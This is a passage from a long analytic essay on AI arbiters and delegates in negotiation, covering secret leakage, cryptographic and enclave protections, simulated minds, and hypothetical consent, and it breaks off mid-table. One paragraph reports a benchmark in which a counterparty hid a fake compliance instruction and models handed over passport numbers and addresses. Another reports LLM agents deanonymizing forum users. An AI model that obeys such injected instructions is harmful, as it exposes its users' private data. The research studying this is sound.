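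In the original negotiation, A chose when to show the buyer's letter and B chose when to mention the debt. Neither told the other the lowest share they would accept. An arbiter needs those limits to compute a deal, and leaking them would hurt the parties more than leaking almost anything else in their files. If A learned that B had nothing to fall back on, A could demand 95 and wait, since B would still be better off with 5 than with no deal.

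*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured the cost of such a leak with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests AI delegates that negotiate for a consumer over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each delegate knows the worst terms the consumer would accept, along with some personal facts. A fixed program plays the other side. It opens with a poor offer and improves it after each refusal, and more so if the delegate produces good evidence. But if the delegate reveals the consumer's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and stays there.

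Liu ran a simple delegate that followed written rules and revealed nothing. On a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful delegate could get, it averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, without changing the delegate's strategy, the average fell to 0. Two language models that had not revealed the limit scored about 0.3 lower when Liu added such a sentence to their first message, counting only the cases where they reached a deal both with and without the sentence.

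Language models often revealed the limit unprompted. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they revealed it in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed the limit more often than they accepted terms worse than it. Even the best performer, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, revealed it when an internet provider offered the model's client a \$140 credit. The model asked for \$165 but added that the client would file a complaint if she got less than \$145, and the deal closed at \$145.

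The other side can also try to extract secrets. In some negotiations, Liu's program hid an instruction in its message, such as a fake compliance check requiring AI agents to confirm the account holder's passport number. The models followed these instructions in 5 to 57 per cent of cases, and one model sent back both the passport number and the home address. Liu added code to block unauthorised agreements. It stopped nearly all of them but did not prevent leaks, because it did not check the messages.

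These results may overstate the danger. The program exploits every limit revealed to it, which Liu says current language models often fail to do, and none of the tested models was a leading commercial system. But an arbiter has a harder job than a delegate, because it holds both parties' secrets and may need to talk to both. If it asks B whether 36 would be enough, B can guess that A might concede at least 36.

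### What an arbiter can find out without asking

Keeping quiet about a secret in a negotiation protects B less than it used to. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, describes how they can work out a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation in which the person never stated it. Only 5.8 per cent of the published privacy research it surveyed dealt with this kind of inference.

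Writing under a false name also protects people less than it used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each user based on their posts and let it search the web. The agent found the right person in 67 per cent of cases, and when it named someone it was right 90 per cent of the time. Each search cost between \$1 and \$4.

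People who once linked to their own profiles weren't trying very hard to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for more careful users. Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, although the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

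They argue that language models mostly use the same clues as a skilled investigator, but at a much lower cost. A landlord would hardly hire an investigator to learn whether a tenant is desperate to stay, but might well pay \$4 for a model to do it. If B once complained about the debt on a forum under a false name, A's delegate could find the post as easily as an arbiter could. So B's secrets are now less safe in actual negotiation than the comparison with an arbiter suggests.

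An arbiter still adds to the risk, because it has B's files, while A's delegate has only a guess. It may also keep what it learns. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy in an AI system, cites experiments in which researchers recovered private information from an AI agent's memory just by sending it questions. An arbiter that settles a dispute between A and B this year and one between A and C next year could leak B's limit to C in the same way.

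### Computing with data that nobody sees

Cryptographers have found ways to compute with secrets without collecting them in one place. In secure multi-party computation, each party splits its secret among several servers. Suppose A splits its outside option of 20 into 57, −81 and 44, which add up to 20, and sends one number to each of three servers. B likewise splits its outside option of 0 into 12, 30 and −42. Each server subtracts B's number from A's, which gives 45, −111 and 86. These results add up to 20, the difference between the outside options, which is all the arbiter needs to calculate Nash's 60/40 split. No server has seen either outside option. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the separate numbers reveal nothing about the secret.

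The servers could still pool their numbers, so the parties have to trust at least one server not to. Computation is another limit. Nash's formula takes a handful of operations, but a simulated negotiation between language models takes trillions, and running the models on split data is far slower than running them normally.

The method also can't hide what the settlement itself gives away. When both parties value money in proportion to its amount, A's share under Nash's rule is

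(100 + A's outside option − B's outside option) / 2.

A knows the rule and its own outside option of 20, so when it gets 60, it can work out that B's outside option was 0. A learns this too late to use it in this deal, but can use it in the next one.

Another approach relies on chips with a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that runs a program without letting even the computer's owner look inside. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed certificate showing which program is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves to solve a problem associated with the economist Kenneth Arrow: an inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but an investor who has heard the description may no longer see a reason to pay.

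In this design, the inventor and the investor each send an AI delegate into the enclave. The inventor's delegate explains the whole invention, and the two delegates bargain over a price, set in the model by Nash's rule. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 without it. An inventor who fears theft keeps quiet and gets 40. In the enclave the invention sells for 70, so both sides gain 30.

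Human negotiators couldn't do this, because an investor can't forget an idea on request. The delegates are still actually negotiating, since either can refuse. But an arbiter could run a simulated negotiation in the same enclave and delete both parties' files afterwards.

Enclaves are not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among enclaves run by different companies. Suppose three companies would have to collude to steal it, each has a 50 per cent chance of leaving evidence, and each would pay a penalty of 10 million if the theft were discovered. They would have a one in eight chance of escaping notice, and each would get a third of the secret's value. On these figures, theft is profitable only if the secret is worth more than 210 million, compared with 10 million for a company acting alone. The calculation assumes that the three risks are independent,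 and a flaw in a chip design that all three companies use would undermine it. Stephenson and colleagues list hardware attacks among their proposal's limitations.

The delegates also have to believe that the enclave is secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) had ten language models play an inventor's delegate and scored how much of the invention each one revealed, from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.30 when the prompt described no enclave and 0.45 when it claimed there was one. A certificate confirming the claim raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed check cut it to 0.09. The models differed widely. With a valid certificate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o revealed much less than it did with the claim alone.

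Bottazzi and Park did not run a real enclave, so they measured only how the models reacted to evidence. An arbiter could avoid the problem if A and B, or experts they trust, checked the certificate before handing over any files. They would still depend on the chip's maker, and the certificate would show only which program was running, not whether its rule was fair.

Parties can also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove single facts without revealing the rest of their information. If the buyer had signed its offer digitally, A could prove that the offer was for at least 20 without naming the buyer. Stephenson and colleagues point out that this works only for people who know what to ask. In their example, a customer buys a "forklift" after checking that it can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers that it is an elephant. An arbiter that never thought to ask about debts could similarly miss any debts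 B had.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. It requires an algorithm to add enough randomness that, for any two sets of data differing only in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(result in S with the first data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S with the second data).

The method limits membership inference, which *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes as working out whether a model was trained on a particular record. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The method suits an arbiter that learns from thousands of past settlements.

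Differential privacy protects A and B from each other far less well than it protects members of a large group, because A and B's settlement is supposed to depend heavily on their own data. Suppose B's outside option could be anything from 0 to 80. A's share under Nash's rule then ranges from 60 down to 20. To hide B's figure with ε at 1, the standard method would add random noise averaging 40 in size, which would make the settlement useless. If the terms depended instead on the average outside option of 10,000 people, one person could change that average by at most 0.008, and the noise could be just as small.

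### Could the model of a person be a person?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the name mind crime to harm that an AI system does to minds inside its own computations. In the example that Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 12*, takes from the book, an AI simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. An arbiter that simulates negotiators would have a similar motive. The argument that it might do wrong has three premises:

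1. To predict accurately how B would negotiate, the arbiter may need a very detailed model of B.
2. A detailed enough model of B may be conscious, or have interests of its own.
3. If so, the arbiter may wrong the model by running it under pressure, copying it or deleting it.

The argument goes back at least to 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Nonperson Predicates* that an AI trying to explain everything people do and say may find that the most accurate model of a person is a simulation detailed enough to be one. He compared this to predicting planets. Early astronomers did fairly well using cycles within cycles. Later ones used the laws of gravity to simulate a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, so accurately that the real planet's unexplained wobbles revealed Neptune.

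He was particularly worried about numbers, because a system that tests many hypotheses and discards most of them might create and destroy trillions of people as it thinks. Arbital's *Mindcrime* calls this the problem of sapient models and gives the example of an AI trying to understand a man named Fred. If Fred might be unhappy, the AI may run thousands or millions of unhappy versions of him. An arbiter could easily reach such numbers, since trying 1,000 versions of A against 1,000 versions of B would mean running a million negotiations for one settlement.

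### How much detail does a prediction need?

An arbiter can predict a lot without simulating anyone in detail, by applying Nash's rule or using past settlements. Even Park and colleagues' simulations, which were fairly accurate about people's attitudes, needed only a general language model and what each person had told the researchers.

The planetary comparison also supports this objection. People could plan a calendar with the old cycles and needed gravity only for finer questions, such as where to find Neptune. An arbiter often has to answer just one coarse question, such as whether B would accept 35. Because people are inconsistent from one day to the next, extra detail may also stop improving predictions long before the model resembles a mind.

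Still, present methods do worst on choices about real money, where an arbiter most needs them to work. Developers trying to close that gap may build more detailed models, and an AI system seeking accuracy might build them without anyone intending it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that a system could reason about what a model would do without running it. That might help, but the reader conceded that such reasoning would also need checking, since it is itself a computation about a person.

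It is unclear whether bargaining for people requires modeling them in detail. The need is most plausible when a system with vast resources tries to predict one person in a situation without precedent, and much less plausible for routine settlements.

### Does acting like B involve feeling like B?

Yudkowsky's case for consciousness starts with how a highly accurate model of him would answer if someone asked whether it was conscious. It would reply that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason he would.

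The argument depends heavily on the phrase "much the same reason". A neuron-by-neuron simulation of B's brain would give B's answer through the same chain of causes as B. A language model could give the same answer because it was trained on millions of sentences in which people call themselves conscious. The argument is therefore strong for brain simulations, which nobody can yet make of a human, but weak for the simulations an arbiter could run today.

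Cruder models may not be entirely safe, though. Yudkowsky asked whether a human mind is the simplest one that can be sentient. If it isn't, a model could be too simple to be B and still feel something. He was also unconvinced that a model couldn't be conscious just because it was made of summaries and probabilities. His reason was that the summaries are still parts of a working system, and nobody knows that such a system feels nothing.

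Philosophers now debate similar questions about the characters that language models play. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes Jonathan Birch's view that a chatbot's lasting personality is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the text connecting the two steps. Keeling and Street reply that the character emerges from the exchange between the user and the model, rather than existing inside one copy of the model. They argue that it may have real beliefs and desires if assuming so is the most efficient way to predict the conversation accurately. They take no position on whether characters have experiences.

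If they are right, useful simulations may be the ones most likely to contain minds. If an arbiter can best predict its model's next offer by treating the model as wanting money and fearing a strike, the model meets something close to their condition. But they make an exception for characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons between two friends. The Ruthless Queen and her bard don't have minds, they argue, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. An arbiter that plays both A and B may be like a player with two characters, in which case the only mind involved, if there is one, is the arbiter's.

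That possibility matters to anyone who judges a simulation by what its characters say. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports the philosopher Simon's view that even if a language model were conscious, its experiences would belong to its underlying computations and not automatically to the character it plays. It also cites Yetter-Chappell's argument that what such a system says about pain or desire wouldn't be a reliable guide to its actual states. A simulated B may therefore beg for mercy without feeling anything, and its cheerfulness wouldn't establish what state the underlying system is in.

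Philosophers also disagree about whether a being must have experiences to matter morally. *Artificial Persons* (2026) says the more common view is that a being matters morally if it can feel pleasure or pain, though some philosophers think any consciousness is enough. Its own account of artificial persons requires neither. It relies on moral powers, John Rawls's term for the capacities to act on a sense of justice and to pursue a conception of a good life. An accurate model of a negotiator would have to imitate both, because people turn down offers they consider unfair and hold out for what they care about. On such an account, the model's moral status would depend on whether it has these capacities or only predicts what someone with them would do.

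### What would the arbiter be doing wrong?

If a model of B can suffer, simulating a hard negotiation makes the model suffer. To find out how long union members would hold out, an arbiter might simulate weeks without pay, then do it again with slightly different workers. A real strike hurts people too, but it happens once, and the workers usually have some say in it. Grace's guide lists blackmail among Bostrom's other reasons for an AI to simulate minds. A ruthless delegate could threaten to mistreat copies of B until B gave in.

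It is harder to judge whether deleting a model is wrong. Arbital counts stopping and erasing a conscious program as murder. But an arbiter can save a copy of a model and restart it later, which it can't do for a human, and people disagree about whether ending one of many identical copies is like a death. If the model can feel anything, making it endure a painful negotiation seems wrong on more ethical views than deleting it after a pleasant one.

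It is also hard to know how much weight to give a small chance of a large wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that models of a certain kind can suffer, and an arbiter runs a million of them. The expected number of victims is 100. But the models are all alike, so the actual number is almost certainly zero, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is a million.

To avoid such gambles, Yudkowsky wanted a test he called a nonperson predicate. It must return 1 for anything that is a person and may return 1 or 0 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that a model isn't a person. The test can be overcautious, and it doesn't have to explain consciousness completely. Any reasonable version should return 0 for Nash's formula and 1 for a brain simulation. It is hard to find a test that also returns 0 for models good enough to be useful, and Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial one.

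In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza suggest a simpler rule: avoid designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. They also argue that people who create beings with moral status would owe them more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their children. So an arbiter's operators could not excuse themselves by saying that the model of B exists only because they made it.

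### Accuracy and permission

Less detailed models reduce both costs. With the posted price of 50 in the buyer and seller example, each party only has to say yes or no, and neither has to be modeled. For most sales, it is reasonable to miss a few more worthwhile trades in order to keep both parties' exact figures private. An arbiter trying to prevent a war has more reason to want accuracy, but leaking a state's true limits is also far more dangerous.

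Other precautions reduce the risk to B's privacy but increase the risk of mistreating the model. Deleting everything when the talks end is the main protection in Stephenson and colleagues' design, but if the deleted files include conscious models, it may also be the worst thing the arbiter does. If the arbiter kept the models, a thief could question a stolen copy of B for as long as it took to learn B's limit. An enclave keeps outsiders from reading B's files, but also from seeing how the arbiter treats the model. Inspectors could partly solve this by approving the program in advance and using the certificate to confirm that the enclave was running it.

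B could give the arbiter permission, which would resolve much of the privacy problem as long as B knows what the arbiter can infer and can refuse without losing too much. But B's permission doesn't cover the other people whose secrets are in B's messages. A's letter, for instance, reveals what a buyer was willing to pay without the buyer's consent.

B's permission is all the arbiter needs if the model has no moral status, but it might not be enough otherwise. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom explains why by comparing kicking over someone's pile of pebbles with kicking someone's dog. Kicking the pebbles could wrong only their owner, because pebbles have no interests, but the dog has interests of its own, so the owner's permission doesn't make kicking it acceptable.

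Unlike a dog, a model of B has B's values and perhaps B's memories. A copy made after B gave permission would remember giving it. People can also commit their future selves to hardship, as a patient does by agreeing to painful surgery, but the patient who suffers the operation is also the one who recovers. Once the arbiter has copied B, the real B stands to receive 40, while the copy undergoes the pressure of the negotiation and is then deleted, so the copy lacks B's reason for agreeing.

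The arbiter could ask the copy for permission and stop if it refused. But the arbiter would have to run the copy to ask, and if Yetter-Chappell is right about such reports, it couldn't simply trust the answer.

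## Does it bind you that you would have agreed?

If B objects to the 60/40 settlement, an arbiter that never asked for B's permission can still point out that B would have agreed to it. Political philosophers have long argued about whether this defence works, because hardly anyone has consented to the state they live under. Some have tried to justify the state by what people would have agreed to. John Rawls, for example, argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles are just if people would choose them without knowing what place in society they would have.

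### No contract at all

In a reply to Rawls that became the standard objection, Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is not "simply a pale form of an actual contract" but "no contract at all". Stark (2000) gives an example in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*. If she agrees to pay someone \$25 to weed her garden, he has a right to the money, but if he weeds it without asking and then tells her she would have agreed to pay \$25, he has no such right, even if he is correct.

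The usual explanation for why hypothetical consent doesn't bind is that consent is a power that has its effect only when someone uses it. The owner of a car can give a neighbour permission to drive it by saying yes. If he hasn't said yes, it is hard to see why it should matter that he would have. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions.

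Dworkin also thought that hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the reasons behind it. B might have agreed to 60/40 because it gives both parties the same gain. If that is a good reason, it supports 60/40 whether or not B would have agreed. Enoch sets out this line of thought in steps, which for A and B would go like this:

1. The settlement is acceptable because B would have agreed to it.
2. B would have agreed to it because of certain reasons.
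3. If one thing holds because of another, it also holds because of whatever explains the other.
4. So the settlement is acceptable because of those reasons.
5. So B's hypothetical agreement does no work in justifying it.

Enoch grants the first four steps for the sake of argument but denies that the fifth follows. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but a biologist may explain its effects better by its solubility, since a soluble substance with a different structure would have the same effects. Similarly, if B actually accepts 40, A may keep 60 whether B was being generous or was just tired of talking. Hypothetical consent could matter in the same way if all that counts is that B would have agreed, for whatever reason. Enoch's reply leaves that possibility open, but anyone who relies on it still has to show that it holds in their case.

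### What an agreement does

If B really agrees to 60/40, the agreement can do several things. It is some evidence that the terms are fair, since B could have refused them. It makes it permissible for the arbiter to pay A out of money that is partly B's. It also gives B an obligation to keep to the deal next year, when B might prefer a different one. (Whether people actually keep such deals better than imposed ones is a separate question.)

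These effects can occur separately. In an example of Enoch's, a person who steps into a boxing ring makes it permissible for the opponent to punch him, whereas a person who promises to meet a friend for lunch creates a duty to turn up. People can also owe it to each other to carry out a deal that was rather unfair.

Hypothetical consent is most useful for showing that terms are fair, because fairness depends on the terms, not on anything B has done. It is less able to make an act permissible, and least able to create an obligation.

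### Fair terms without an obligation

Stark accepts that hypothetical consent can't create a political obligation or justify coercion, but argues that many theories never used it for those purposes. Rawls used hypothetical agreement to justify principles of justice. He appealed to a separate natural duty to support just institutions to explain why citizens should comply. In her view, Dworkin's objection therefore doesn't apply to theories that aim only to show which principles are justified.

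Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* gives the example of the card game Hearts. Some people play with a rule that nobody may throw a heart on the first trick. If the players didn't adopt this rule beforehand, one of them can't fairly impose it halfway through a hand by saying that the others would have accepted it. But if players who want a game of skill would have accepted it, that shows the rule is reasonable.

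Stark's defence has two premises. The first is that people have equal moral standing, so nobody may coerce others just to serve his own ends. The second is that neither God nor nature sets a standard of justice independent of what people have reason to accept. Someone who thinks the fairest split is the one that produces the most happiness will reject the second premise and won't care much what B would have agreed to.

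The defence also helps an arbiter less than it may seem to, because Stark has idealised people in mind and the arbiter is predicting a real person. The philosopher David Estlund draws this distinction in a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*. One kind of hypothetical consent depends on a particular person's actual attitudes, and another on what anyone would accept if they met some standard, such as being rational or impartial.

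When A has most of the bargaining power, the 80/20 split that the real B would have accepted shows only what a weak party would put up with. An idealised B who didn't know which party they would be might well have insisted on something more equal. The idealised B's agreement would be better evidence of fairness, but the arbiter's designers would have to decide what an ideal bargainer is like. Stark acknowledges a similar problem in Hearts, since a player who prefers luck to skill would choose different rules.

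Even if the arbiter's terms are fair, B can ask why this arbiter should have any say over B's affairs. Stark makes a comparable point about governments. Canada's government may be perfectly legitimate, but an American at home has no duty to obey it.

### When nobody can ask

Hypothetical consent is hardest to dismiss in medical emergencies. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need consent, which she can't give but would have given. Enoch compares her with an unconscious Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Survival would be equally good for both women, and neither has consented or refused, but it still seems to matter that one of them would have refused.

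Enoch then considers a man who would also have refused treatment, but only because he is afraid of needles. Treating him while he is unconscious seems fine. Enoch says the cases differ because the Christian Scientist sees her commitment as part of who she is and wants to keep it, while the man would probably be glad to lose his fear.

Enoch uses these cases to distinguish two reasons for caring about consent. Non-alienation is a person's interest in living by their own deep commitments. Sovereignty is their interest in having the last word. Enoch illustrates sovereignty with his daughter, who sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but if he insists, the decision is his.

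Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes protect non-alienation but can't replace sovereignty. The unconscious patient can't decide, but her doctors can at least avoid treatment that violates her commitments. A and B, however, can speak for themselves. Enoch thinks contracts and political authority are largely about sovereignty, and says a dictatorship whose policies match everyone's deep commitments is still a dictatorship. An arbiter that imposed a deal B would have liked would have the same fault on a smaller scale.

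One objection is that the patient's commitments might be all that matters, even in the hospital case. Enoch considers a believer who, if he were conscious, would give in to his fear of death and ask for the transfusion. His commitments count against treating him, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch isn't sure what the doctors should do, but he suspects that this patient differs from both a firm believer and a non-believer. If so, commitments and hypothetical consent both matter. His suspicion is rather weak support for the view that hypothetical consent has a role of its own.

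Another case, which Enoch takes from Japa Pallikkathayil, is more awkward for an arbiter. A colleague would happily lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. B could feel the same way about 60/40. B would then have a complaint even though B would have agreed. Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would want others to do for the colleague as he actually is. Presumably the adviser would want you to ask him.

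### Predicting what a patient would choose

Doctors who want to follow an unconscious patient's wishes often have to ask relatives. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' choices in imagined medical situations with the predictions of relatives or other surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Patients answered while well enough to take part, so the studies don't establish what they would have wanted in a real emergency. Other researchers found that guessing the most common choice could be about as accurate as asking a surrogate.

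Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor" in 2014, which would use facts such as a patient's age to estimate what the patient would want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's writing. They argued that it was technically feasible but did not show that it would predict patients' wishes better than relatives do. Park and colleagues' mixed results with personal interviews give some reason for caution.

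Still, an arbiter's accuracy matters most when nobody can ask the person concerned. A predictor that was right 80 per cent of the time could be a real improvement in a hospital, where the alternative is a relative's guess, but it would be a poor substitute for asking B, who can answer.

### When a refusal may not count

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, proposes a way people could come under an obligation without agreeing to it. He notes that people who think authority requires consent accept that some consent is null, for example if someone gave it under threat, but treat every refusal as effective, however bad the reasons for it. He asks why a refusal can't be null too.

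Estlund's example is a plane crash. A flight attendant tells Joe, an uninjured passenger, to do as she says so that they can help the injured. Joe wrongly refuses. If authority requires consent, he has escaped hers by behaving despicably. Estlund argues that Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed, and calls this "normative consent". On this view, Joe has a duty to fetch bandages when she tells him to, even if he correctly thinks they should secure the drinking water first.

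Estlund applies this even if the flight attendant never asks Joe. Because a refusal would have made no difference, it doesn't matter that Joe had no chance to refuse. An arbiter could use the same argument to defend imposing a peace settlement on a state that never saw the terms, provided it would have been wrong for the state to reject them.

In most bargaining, though, refusing isn't wrong. B is entitled to turn down 40 in the hope of getting 45. Even a wrongful refusal often has to be respected. If you have lent me your car several times and I unfairly refuse to lend you mine, you still may not take it. Estlund contrasts this with a flatmate who never lets you play the stereo, where eventually you no longer have to respect the refusals. He admitted in 2005 that he had no criterion for telling such cases apart.

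In the later chapter he suggests that people may have a weaker interest in avoiding duties than in keeping others from interfering with them or their property. He considers this idea unfinished. If it is right, B might have a duty to hand over the money even though the arbiter had no right to take it from B's account.

Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to the argument that the underlying reasons are enough to explain the duty. If Joe ought to agree because the injured need help, perhaps he ought to obey for that reason alone. Estlund replies that a requirement to agree can help explain Joe's duty even though something else explains the requirement. This may rescue the theory, but an arbiter that relied on it would both write the terms and judge whether it was wrong to reject them, so it could cancel any refusal it disagreed with.

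### B would have agreed, but now says no

Suppose the arbiter's prediction was right last month, but B now refuses 60/40. B may have misunderstood something. Enoch describes a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge who doesn't share a language with the only bystander. Holding him back may be permissible, because he would change his plans if he knew about the danger. Once an interpreter has explained the danger, that justification no longer applies. An arbiter can usually explain the facts to B straight away, so it has little excuse for overriding B in the meantime.

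B's refusal is also evidence against the prediction. Suppose the arbiter was 90 per cent sure that B would accept on reflection. Suppose also that a fifth of people who would accept on reflection refuse at first, as does everyone who wouldn't. After B refuses, the arbiter should be only about 64 per cent sure (0.18 out of 0.28).

But better evidence wouldn't settle the matter. If the arbiter were still 99 per cent sure that a calmer B would accept, it would have a good reason to ask again tomorrow. It would not have B's consent on Enoch's account, because the decision belongs to B as B is now. On Estlund's account, B's refusal would have no force only if it were wrong and of the right kind. Neither account gives the arbiter a general right to put its prediction ahead of B's actual objection.

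### One mind reasoning for everyone

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a different objection to Rawls's thought experiment, which is that anyone can carry it out alone. This objection applies even if the terms are fair. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), Habermas argued that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it as a participant in a discussion, and that justifying a norm requires people to actually hold such discussions.

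His first reason was that each person is the final judge of their own interests. His second was that people describe their interests in terms they share with others, who must be able to challenge those descriptions. An arbiter that simulates a thousand voices is still reasoning alone in this sense, because the real B isn't there to correct it if it has misdescribed B.

Real discussions, however, never meet Habermas's conditions. Some of the people affected are absent, some are afraid to speak, and time is limited. Judging whether the outcome is valid therefore requires asking what people would have accepted in a better discussion, which again relies on hypothetical consent.

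In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas also accepted that parties whose interests simply conflict may have to bargain instead of reasoning their way to agreement, but he required a bargaining procedure that they could justify to each other. A and B would not need to reach 60/40 through discussion, as long as they had a real say in how the arbiter reached it.

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, focus on the people who lose. Someone who is outvoted can see how the votes were counted, and so has a reason to accept the result. If a language model makes the decision, the loser can't inspect how it got from people's preferences to its verdict, and a second run might have produced a different one. When the stakes are high, people also have an incentive to manipulate the model.

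Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for reconciling competing interests has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They think language models can't meet these conditions now and arguably never will. More accurate models wouldn't solve this. In one project they discuss, 84 per cent of participants said that a statement written by a model captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be more critical if more depended on the statement.

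Their argument counts more against a simulated negotiation than against a formula. They grant that people can inspect and reproduce a mathematical rule for combining preferences, and A and B could check Nash's 60/40 by hand. Their comparison with voting also sets a high standard for a private dispute, since ordinary haggling isn't transparent and often isn't fair. But B can walk away from haggling, so an arbiter has less need to be transparent if B can refuse its terms.

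### Agreeing to the procedure

Suppose A and B signed a contract under which an arbitrator would settle any dispute between them, and the arbitrator awards B only 35. B never agreed to 35 and would have refused it in a negotiation, but still has to accept it because B used the power of consent in signing the contract. Enoch suggests that consenting to an arbitrator's authority may give the arbitrator the power to create duties.

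B's agreement to accept whatever the arbitrator decides is actual consent, not hypothetical consent. Stark gives a similar example of someone who agrees to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still being repaired. Her consent is real, even though the situation is hypothetical when she agrees.

The law treats it as real too. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. They can refuse if, for example, there was no valid agreement to arbitrate, the losing party couldn't present its case, or the arbitrator decided something the agreement didn't cover. They generally can't refuse just because they think the arbitrator was wrong.

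Someone who accepts an outcome has seen the terms. B could accept a computed settlement this way, by reading it and saying yes. Someone who accepts a procedure agrees to a range of possible outcomes because the other side has agreed to the same range. If B could reject 35 on seeing it, A could have rejected 65 in B's favour, and the agreement would have been useless to both. But the agreement binds B only within its scope, so if B agreed to arbitration over a debt, the arbitrator can't also decide where B lives.

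### Agreeing to a procedure nobody understands

People can consent to a procedure without knowing how it will turn out. If A and B agree to toss a coin, neither knows who will win, but both know what will decide it. With an arbiter built on a language model, B may not know what will decide the result.

Estlund points out that ignorance doesn't always undermine consent. If I lend you my car, my consent is probably still valid if I didn't know you would change the radio station, but arguably null if I didn't know you had no driving licence. Some of an arbiter's hidden settings are as trivial as the radio station, but others, such as the bargaining rule or who speaks first, can move real money from one party to the other.

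If B agreed to "a fair computed settlement" and A's lawyers then chose the rule and the speaking order, B's consent hardly covers the result. B could give much better consent, without having to understand the code, after hearing what information the arbiter would use, which rule it would apply and what the worst likely outcome was.

Nobody understands how a human arbitrator's brain works either. The parties rely on the arbitrator's record and reasons, and on their own experience of how people make decisions. They could test an AI arbiter on hundreds of invented disputes before they sign, which no human arbitrator would put up with. These tests could give B a better idea of what to expect from the arbiter than most people have of a human one. They would be less helpful if the real dispute was unlike the invented ones, or if the operator later replaced the model.

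Consent also becomes less convincing as it covers more. Estlund notes that if consent were valid whenever it truly expressed a person's will, people could consent to become slaves, and many philosophers reject that view for this reason. Giving an arbiter power over all of one's future disputes, with no way to withdraw, is far less extreme. But B would have to make that decision with only what B knows today, while the arbiter may change and disputes may arise that nobody has thought of yet. An agreement that covers one contract for two years requires much less foresight.

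B must also have been able to say no. Many American workers have accepted arbitration clauses because their jobs required them. If every employer in a town used the same AI arbiter, a worker there could understand the procedure, sign the form and still have little choice.

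## Do people keep settlements better when they made them?

B has to decide each month whether to pay A, whatever B morally owes under terms it never chose. If people like B keep a promise four times in five when they negotiated the terms, a promise of 60 is worth 48 to A. If they keep it only three times in five when an arbiter set the terms, it is worth 36. An arbiter could therefore set exactly the right terms and still leave A worse off than a negotiation would have.

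It is hard to tell whether people keep settlements better because they made them, since people who manage to reach agreements may be the kind who keep any deal.

### A vote that the computer could override

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators got 50 points each and two defectors got 40 each. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10. By the tenth round, only 7 per cent were cooperating.

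The groups then voted on what amounted to a fine of 12 points for defecting against a cooperator. With the fine, that move earned only 48 points, so a player did best to cooperate if they were at least about 94 per cent sure that the other would too. The threshold was that high because cooperating with a defector still earned only 10. Just over half the students voted for the fine.

The computer then decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether their group had the fine and whether the vote or the computer had decided.

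In the next round, 72 per cent of players cooperated when their group had voted in the fine, compared with 50 per cent when the computer had imposed it. Part of this gap comes from selection, because groups that vote for a fine contain more supporters, and supporters cooperate more. But everyone had voted, so Dal Bó and colleagues could compare people who had voted the same way. The table shows how many of them cooperated.

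| How the player voted | Group's vote brought in the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
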